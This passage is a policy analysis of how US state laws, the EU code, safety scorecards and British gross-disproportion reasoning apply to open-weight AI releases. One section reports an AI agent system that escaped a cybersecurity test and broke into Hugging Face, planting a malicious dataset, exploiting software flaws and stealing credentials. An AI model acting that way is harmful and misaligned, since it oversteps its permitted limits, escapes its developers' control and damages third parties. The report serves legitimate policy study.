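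The three American state laws are about disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), contains no exemption for open weights in its definitions or main duties. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers publishing the weights.

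A developer must therefore publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model for download. A large developer, one that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year together with its affiliates, must also summarise in the report its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Its framework must explain how it judges whether its mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model.

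California doesn't set a minimum for those mitigations. The framework has to describe the company's approach to incorporating recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An open-weight developer could truthfully state that it has no misuse monitoring, and explain why, without breaking this rule. But it can't make materially false claims about its risks, and it must follow its published framework.

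The security requirements work much as they do in the EU. The framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased" weights, so this requirement no longer applies after publication. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident, unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, also becomes very unlikely once anyone may download them. An open-weight developer must still report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the 15-day deadline starts only when it discovers the incident, and it may never discover it.

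California is stricter than DeepSeek about what counts as already available elsewhere. The state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore rely on this exception by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's open-weight model, which limits the drift described in the previous section.

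New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's text uses a similar definition of deployment and the same four kinds of incident, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the protection of unreleased weights among the subjects a framework must cover. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The Act therefore leaves out hosts, which are often the only companies able to monitor how people use an open-weight model.

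Illinois goes further in checking developers' compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits. An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they meet the law's requirements and how well their internal controls work. The process is the same whether or not a developer hosts its model, so the audits could produce comparable evidence about open and closed companies.

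The same text shows how drafters can overlook open release. A developer must keep each audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". A hosted model's deployment ends when the company switches it off, but it is unclear when deployment ends for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Size may exempt more open-weight developers than any rule about openness. All three laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per active weight for each token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active weights, so a model of that design would reach 10²⁶ only after

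10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The model would cross the EU threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens. The true total may differ because reinforcement learning and other later training also count. Still, a model that activates few of its weights at each step can be very capable and stay below the American threshold. Even if its model exceeds that threshold, a developer with under $500 million in revenue avoids most of the duties and has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

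### Time to stop a release

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have gone beyond disclosure. According to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), it would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same standard would have applied to open and closed models, but it might have allowed a developer to host a model with filters and account bans in place while prohibiting it from publishing that model.

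New York never applied that rule. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that the changes replaced much of the Act's text with text from California's law, which has no such ban.

The idea has returned at the federal level, in bills pending in Congress in late 2026 that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. None had become law by early December. For an open-weight model, this power is useful only before publication, so its value depends on how early the government learns of the planned release and sees the evidence.

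Existing rules require very little warning before a model is released. The state laws allow a developer to publish its transparency report when it releases the weights. EU signatories must normally give the AI Office their full report by the time they place a model on the market, but a company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The office could still have a company restrict access to a hosted model after reading the full report, but with an open-weight model, it might receive the test results three weeks after the public got the weights.

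A law could fix this by requiring the evidence some weeks before any irreversible release, without setting a separate safety standard. It would cover open-weight releases because they are permanent, and closed developers only if they did something equally permanent.

The White House also runs a voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web, the review covers certain closed models and reportedly no open-source ones so far. The article doesn't quote the framework or give a reason, so it is weak evidence that the government deliberately exempted open-source models. The review may instead have begun with the companies that had the most capable models.

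If the report is right, the review misses the releases where an early look would be most valuable. CAISI tests open-weight models in other ways, but it assessed GLM-5.2 only after its release, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite CAISI's findings.

### What scorecards do with a missing safeguard

Scorecards rank companies against each other, so they can't leave the comparison as vague as a law can. Their designers have to decide how to score a developer on a safeguard it can't use because of how it releases its models.

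The choice matters least for a scorecard that measures disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, uses 100 yes-or-no questions about what developers reveal. An open-weight developer can describe its training data or testing as fully as a closed one can. But some answers apply to only one channel. Stanford's report on DeepSeek, for example, quotes the privacy policy for the company's hosted service. A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a company can fully disclose that it has no safeguards.

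AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assess what companies do about safety. The institute asks a panel of experts to grade each company, so they can consider how it releases its models. Two experts could still disagree about whether missing misuse monitoring is a failure or irrelevant. AI Lab Watch, which last published in September 2025, combined marks on separate criteria into an overall score, so how it treated a missing item could directly affect that score.

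An example with invented marks shows by how much. A scorecard has ten equally weighted items, each worth 100 points. An open-weight developer averages 70 on six of them, such as capability testing and governance. The other four are input and output filters, account bans, misuse monitoring and patching, which it can't apply to downloaded copies. Three closed developers have overall scores of 75, 60 and 50. If *s* is the average mark that the open-weight developer gets for the four missing items, its overall score is

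(6 × 70 + 4*s*) ÷ 10 = 42 + 0.4*s*

| Treatment of the four items | Value of *s* | Overall score | Rank out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 42 | Fourth |
| Not applicable, and left out | 70 in effect | 70 | Second |
| Marks for substitute measures | 30 | 54 | Third |

The developer's conduct is the same in all three rows. Leaving the items out has the same effect as assuming the developer would have done as well on them as on everything else.

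Dropping items also rewards publication. Suppose the closed developer in last place gets its score of 50 by averaging 65 on the first six items and 27.5 on the other four. If it published its weights, it would give up the little protection it had, but the scorecard would drop those four items and its score would rise to 65, above the developer at 60.

A zero avoids this and is accurate if the item measures how well the public is protected, because nobody is monitoring the downloaded copies, whatever the reason. But all four zeros come from the single decision to publish, so the designer should check that 40% of the total is a sensible weight for it. Zeros also prevent a developer from earning marks on these items through another form of protection.

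Giving marks for substitute measures is the fairest option in principle, but it is the hardest to apply. The grader needs evidence that the substitute reduces the same risk, such as the results of a worst-case test on a model with filtered training data. The designer must also avoid counting a measure twice. If data filtering already earns marks among the first six items, it should earn more as a substitute only for protection that those marks don't reflect. Closed developers should be able to claim substitutes on the same terms.

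Readers who distrust the grader's 30 can calculate what score would change the ranking. The open-weight developer would need 45 on the four items to tie with the closed developer at 60, and 82.5 to tie with the leader. Readers can then judge whether its evidence justifies a mark that high, if the scorecard includes the marks for each item.

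## Whether publishing weights is itself below the benchmark

Neither the EU's code of practice nor the three American state laws treat publishing a model's weights as a breach in itself. A regulator that borrowed its reasoning from British safety law could still conclude that it is one:

1. A developer must adopt the safeguards that leading developers use, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.
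2. Keeping the weights private is one of those safeguards.
3. Keeping them private is practicable, since leading developers do it.
4. Nothing a developer can do before release protects the public as well.
5. So a developer that publishes the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model falls below the benchmark.

The argument needs another premise, that the burden of withholding the weights is not grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided. The third premise shows only that a developer can keep its weights private, but under the first, a developer is also excused if the burden would be grossly disproportionate. That burden is lighter for a company that has always sold access to its models than for one whose users depend on downloads. The argument also has to be limited to dangerous models, because withholding a harmless one removes no risk, and even a small burden would then be disproportionate.

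The first premise is too strong if it makes a practice compulsory merely because a leading firm follows it, an inference HSE lists as a fallacy. But the argument doesn't need that version. HSE tells its inspectors to presume that a firm should adopt a risk-reducing measure unless the firm shows gross disproportion. This presumption applies whatever competitors do, so leading developers' behaviour is only evidence that a measure is feasible.

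Copying the leading developers would also produce an odd rule. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and Meta those of Muse Spark Open, but both keep more capable models private. A company that followed their example would withhold its best model even if it were weak, and publish its second best even if it were dangerous. The regulator therefore needs a threshold based on what a model can do.

### Secrecy as a business choice

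Closed developers sell access to their models, so they would have a reason to keep the weights private even if nobody misused them. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed. A company concerned only about misuse could publish an old model once equally capable ones were available to download.

A measure can protect people whatever the reason for it, but the reason affects what a regulator can infer about cost. When HSE calculates what a measure costs a firm, it subtracts the firm's own gains from it. A closed developer gains sales by keeping its weights private, so its net cost may be zero. Webster describes what a Chinese start-up gains from publishing, including attention that helps it find investors and staff, and a way to reach users it lacks the chips to serve. Such a start-up would give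 up much more than a closed developer by withholding its weights, so the fact that Anthropic and Google keep theirs private is poor evidence of what the start-up could reasonably bear.

Developers that withhold weights to their own disadvantage provide better evidence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, which usually publishes its weights, delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks and had vetted security partners evaluate it during that time. Anthropic turned away paying customers when it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders. DeepSeek's policy allows it to host a model without publishing the weights. At least some developers therefore treat withholding as a safety practice, including some that normally favour openness, although a two-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than never publishing.

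Supporters of openness have business interests too. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run downloaded models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Because interests are this mixed, a regulator will learn more from examining the effects of withholding weights than from asking who profits.

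### Whether open release is a different activity

The second premise also depends on applying the same standard to selling access to a model and publishing its weights. These may be different activities with different good practices. People don't fault a car maker for lacking a bus company's trained drivers and control room, although both help people travel. A standard written for hosted services might not cover downloads, and an open-weight developer would then be judged on the measures it can take, such as data filtering and worst-case testing.

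HSE's rule on substitutes limits this objection. A firm may control a risk in its own way, but HSE "does not normally accept a lower standard of protection" than current good practice would provide. Without this rule, a fireworks company could avoid storage rules by calling its open-air stockpile a different kind of business.

The claim is most convincing where publication gives people something that a hosted service can't. A programmer who wants cheap help with code can use either a hosted model or a downloaded one. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside server needs its own copy, and so does a researcher who studies the weights. A regulator could meet some of these needs without full publication by letting a few vetted hospitals and laboratories have the weights, though each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak.

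Calling open release a separate activity doesn't settle the matter in the developer's favour either. Where a high hazard has no adequate good practice, HSE goes back to weighing the risk against the sacrifice. The outcome then depends on what people lose when a developer withholds the weights.

### What withholding costs researchers, competitors and private users

Some research is difficult without open weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers give special access to people studying defensive security, but that academics studying offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Closed developers could fix part of this by admitting more outside researchers, but they would still choose who looks for faults in their products. Experiments that alter the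 weights would also need much deeper access than most hosted services allow.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights increase competition among model developers, cloud services, chip makers and application companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Prices suggest how much money is at stake. On a general index of ability, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. These figures date from GLM-5.3's launch, when Z.ai sold the model only as a service and had not yet published the weights, so a cheap rival can put pressure on prices without an open release. Publishing the weights also lets other hosts compete to serve the model, and it protects customers if the developer later raises its prices or retires the model.

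Privacy is harder to provide without publishing weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists the analysis of sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A law firm, for example, can use a model on its clients' files and keep them in-house only if it can run the model there too.

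If a developer withheld its next model, these users could keep using the ones they have already downloaded. They would lose only the new model's advantage over the best existing alternative. A regulator that counts only the marginal risk of a release should also count only its marginal benefit.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, and the company needed an open-weight model to find out what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system planted a malicious dataset and used two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The system then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of separate actions during the attack. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the system used. Hall identifies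 it as an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The security team first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the provider's filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

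The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Within hours, it had reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated the real damage from decoys, which would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

According to The Next Web, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

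The evidence supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 helped after Hugging Face had noticed the break-in, and the company doesn't estimate how much damage the quicker analysis prevented. Hugging Face also has hardware and AI specialists that most hospitals lack. But Papadatos's point about speed doesn't address the company's problem, which was that the filters on closed models held up its investigation while the attacker faced no such restriction.

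Closed developers can reduce this problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a programme that supports malware analysis and incident response, and has a further tier that offers specialised models for authorised security testing. One of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer high-risk requests. A company that enrolled before an attack might avoid the lockout, but its logs and credentials would still go to an outside provider.

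Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an incident occurs. It also states that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That experience is a good reason for defenders to have some capable open-weight model. It is a weaker reason to publish each stronger one, because Hugging Face could have used GLM-5.2 even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. This reasoning will become less convincing if attackers' models keep improving and those defenders can download do not.

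The break-in also shows a limit of the argument against publishing weights. OpenAI had kept the attacking model's weights private, but the model still got into another company's systems. Keeping weights private makes misuse by outsiders harder, but it doesn't stop the developer from losing control of its own tests.

### Applying gross disproportion

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by an association of pipeline operators, expresses gross disproportion as a ratio. A firm may leave out a safety measure if

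*C* ÷ *B* > *DF*

where *C* is the measure's cost, *B* is the value of the harm it avoids, and *DF* is the disproportion factor. The draft gives no single value for the factor, only that it starts above 1 and depends on the circumstances.

When the measure is withholding a model's weights, *C* is the benefit people lose and *B* is the expected harm they avoid. Suppose that withholding avoids $100 million of expected harm and the factor is 3. The developer must withhold the weights unless the lost benefits exceed $300 million. If the lost benefits were $250 million, they would exceed the harm by $150 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour publishing, but the developer would still have to withhold the weights under gross disproportion.

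Suppose that people can already download an equally capable model, so that withholding the new one avoids only $5 million of harm. The limit falls to $15 million. The lost benefits will also be much smaller, because legitimate users can download the existing model too, so the lower limit does not necessarily make publication easier to justify. The developer may publish if those users would lose $20 million, but not if they would lose $8 million.

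GLM-5.3 shows why the comparison must cover both sides. It tied with Kimi K3 on the general index of ability, and people could already download K3, whose weights Moonshot had published on 27 July, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Many ordinary users would therefore have lost fairly little if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3. But in Z.ai's own tests of building exploits against hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and K3 only 32.2%, so the release may have added much more for attackers than for a typical user. GLM-5.3 also has about a quarter as many weights as K3, which should make it easier for both ordinary users and attackers to run.

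A regulator also has to decide whose losses to count. HSE describes the sacrifice as what it takes to implement a measure, which normally means the firm's own expense. On that reading, a hospital's loss of a useful model might not count, and almost any developer with a profitable hosted service would have to withhold its weights. Counting users' losses as well is fairer, since the harms being weighed already include harms to people outside the company. But the regulator should avoid counting the same money twice. If customers pay $30 million more for hosted access than they would have spent running the weights themselves, the developer receives that $30 million, so their loss and its gain cancel out.

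Defence should go on the harm side of the calculation, and this can change the result. Suppose that a release would cause $100 million of harm, help defenders prevent $40 million of other damage, and bring $200 million of unrelated benefits. If the regulator adds the defensive gain to the benefits, the ratio is

(200 + 40) ÷ 100 = 2.4

and the developer must withhold. If it subtracts the gain from the harm, the ratio is

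200 ÷ (100 − 40) ≈ 3.3

and the developer may publish. The second method makes more sense because preventing an attack and not causing one have the same value to the victim. The extra weight that the law gives to safety should therefore apply to both.

Uncertainty about the expected harm will often matter more than the choice of factor. An expected harm of $100 million could mean a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would calculate an expected harm of $10 million and a limit of $30 million. If the lost benefits are $200 million, the developer must withhold the weights under the first estimate but may publish them under the second. No test of a model's abilities can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of disaster from a 0.1% chance. Under British law the developer has the burden of proof, so it would have to justify the lower figure.

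### If other developers publish anyway

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. On this view, publishing one's weights does little more harm than withholding them, because somebody else will release an equally capable model.

The effect of withholding weights depends on how soon another developer publishes an equally capable model. AISI sees the lag between open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. If the $100 million of harm would build up evenly over 20 months but a rival publishes such a model after five, withholding avoids only $25 million of it. Legitimate users also wait only five months, so the benefits they lose shrink in the same proportion, and the ratio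 of harm avoided to benefits lost stays the same.

The table uses a factor of 3 and assumes that withholding the weights would cost legitimate users $200 million if no rival published. The second row assumes that a second model of equal ability would add no harm or benefit. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Harm avoided | Limit on lost benefits | Benefits lost | May the developer publish? |
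|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model for 20 months | 100 | 300 | 200 | No |
| Rival publishes after five months | 25 | 75 | 50 | No |
| Equal model already downloadable, new one much cheaper to run | 5 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Equal model already downloadable, new one little cheaper to run | 5 | 15 | 8 | No |

A rival's plans are therefore a weaker excuse than they first appear, and even weaker if defenders use the five months to fix their software.

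Stoica's objection is stronger against a national rule than against a single developer's duty. If a British or American regulator forbade publication, the rule would bind domestic companies, but people could still download Chinese models. Amodei similarly argues that the proposal to ban American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

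Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. This could give hospitals and companies a better-protected model to build on. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since attackers can pick whichever available model suits them.

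Restraint would matter more if China joined in. Webster notes that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change that. Amodei is also hopeful about limited cooperation on biological weapons, which endanger China as much as anyone else. Until there is such an agreement, a national regulator can include a foreign rival's likely release in its estimate of the harm avoided, as in the table, without treating that release as a complete excuse.

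### Whether anything before release protects as well

The fourth premise is a claim about current technology, and one good counterexample would disprove it. It looks sound for hacking as of December 2026, because Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's security training removed only part of the model's hacking ability. It is less certain for biology, where results conflict on how much text an attacker needs to restore filtered knowledge. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising way to make open-weight models safer.

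A regulator could allow for progress by treating the premise as a presumption that the developer may rebut separately for each risk area. If a developer made serious attempts at retraining and showed that it had an equivalent safeguard, the argument would no longer count against publishing that model. If it could show this for biology but not for hacking, it would still have to withhold the model unless the burden of doing so was grossly disproportionate.

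Another objection is that the weights are the wrong thing to guard. Foerster told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that lets a model act on files, run code and work on its own. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. This is a good reason to test models with strong harnesses. But an attacker can build or download a harness far more easily than train a leading model, so the weights remain the harder part to get. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model themselves and control the system around it.

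### Four positions

Few participants in this debate support a complete ban or unlimited release. Published positions fall roughly into four groups, which differ mainly in who has to prove what before a developer publishes weights.

The companies behind the July 2026 letter oppose a presumption against openness. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and reports that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. The companies acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that developers can't control the weights after release. But they want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", and they reject the idea that closed models are automatically safer. Delangue's company was among the first to sign. In his remarks to Hall, Stoica also questions leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

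*When guardrails go wrong*, an editorial, defends a similar view by comparing a language model to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mostly on how people use it. The comparison works poorly for a model that can find a software flaw and write the exploit for a user who could do neither. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier with open weights than with most products, because a developer can't recall them after the harm occurs. The signatories would have a stronger case if they accepted convincing test results as a demonstration of harm.

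Companies that signed the letter could still have concerns about particular releases. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page.

Amodei supports a capability threshold. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing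 a defence would take years.

His statement does not specify which test results should stop a developer from publishing. Papadatos says more directly that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which is close to the conclusion of the argument in premises. Mishcon de Reya more mildly recommends that regulation focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

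A threshold for hacking ability might have allowed the release of Kimi K3 and stopped that of GLM-5.3, though the two came out only a month apart. In the joint American and British tests, K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable closed models succeeded in an average of 20 with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3 did much better than K3 on Z.ai's own exploit tests.

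Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, takes an approach that leads toward a separate benchmark for open release. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that the risks of these models can be managed and that existing methods can meaningfully reduce them. A standard built on those methods would list measures that an open-weight developer can take, instead of server-side safeguards that it can't use. DeepSeek applies the same idea in its special conditions for publishing weights. A separate standard could become a lower one, however, if developers get credit for doing everything possible even when that isn't enough. The regulator could prevent this by setting the same limit on residual risk for open and closed releases.

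Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel come closest to a presumption against publishing advanced models. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, says developers should open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as British safety law does. The paper does not oppose openness in general, but it proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by all three, adds that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. It also criticises OpenAI for judging gpt-oss partly against other available models, which it calls a moving target.

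The table applies the four positions to three kinds of release. It fills in some details that their supporters leave open.

| Position | Weak research model | First openly available model to give attackers serious help | Model no more dangerous than one people can already download |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption against openness | Publish | Publish, unless a regulator can point to demonstrated harm | Publish |
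| Capability threshold | Publish without special tests | Test, and withhold if the model is over the threshold | Same as for the first such model |
| Separate benchmark | Publish after basic checks | Publish if the model meets the standard for open release | Publish if it meets the same standard |
| Presumption against publication | Publish, under light conditions | Withhold until the developer shows that it has reduced the risk enough | Withhold until the developer shows the same |

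In the last column, gross disproportion can give a different answer from all of these. It would let a developer publish a model over a fixed threshold if the model's added benefits were large enough compared with its added harm. But it could also require a developer to withhold a near copy of a model that people already have, because even a little extra harm can outweigh a benefit that is close to zero.
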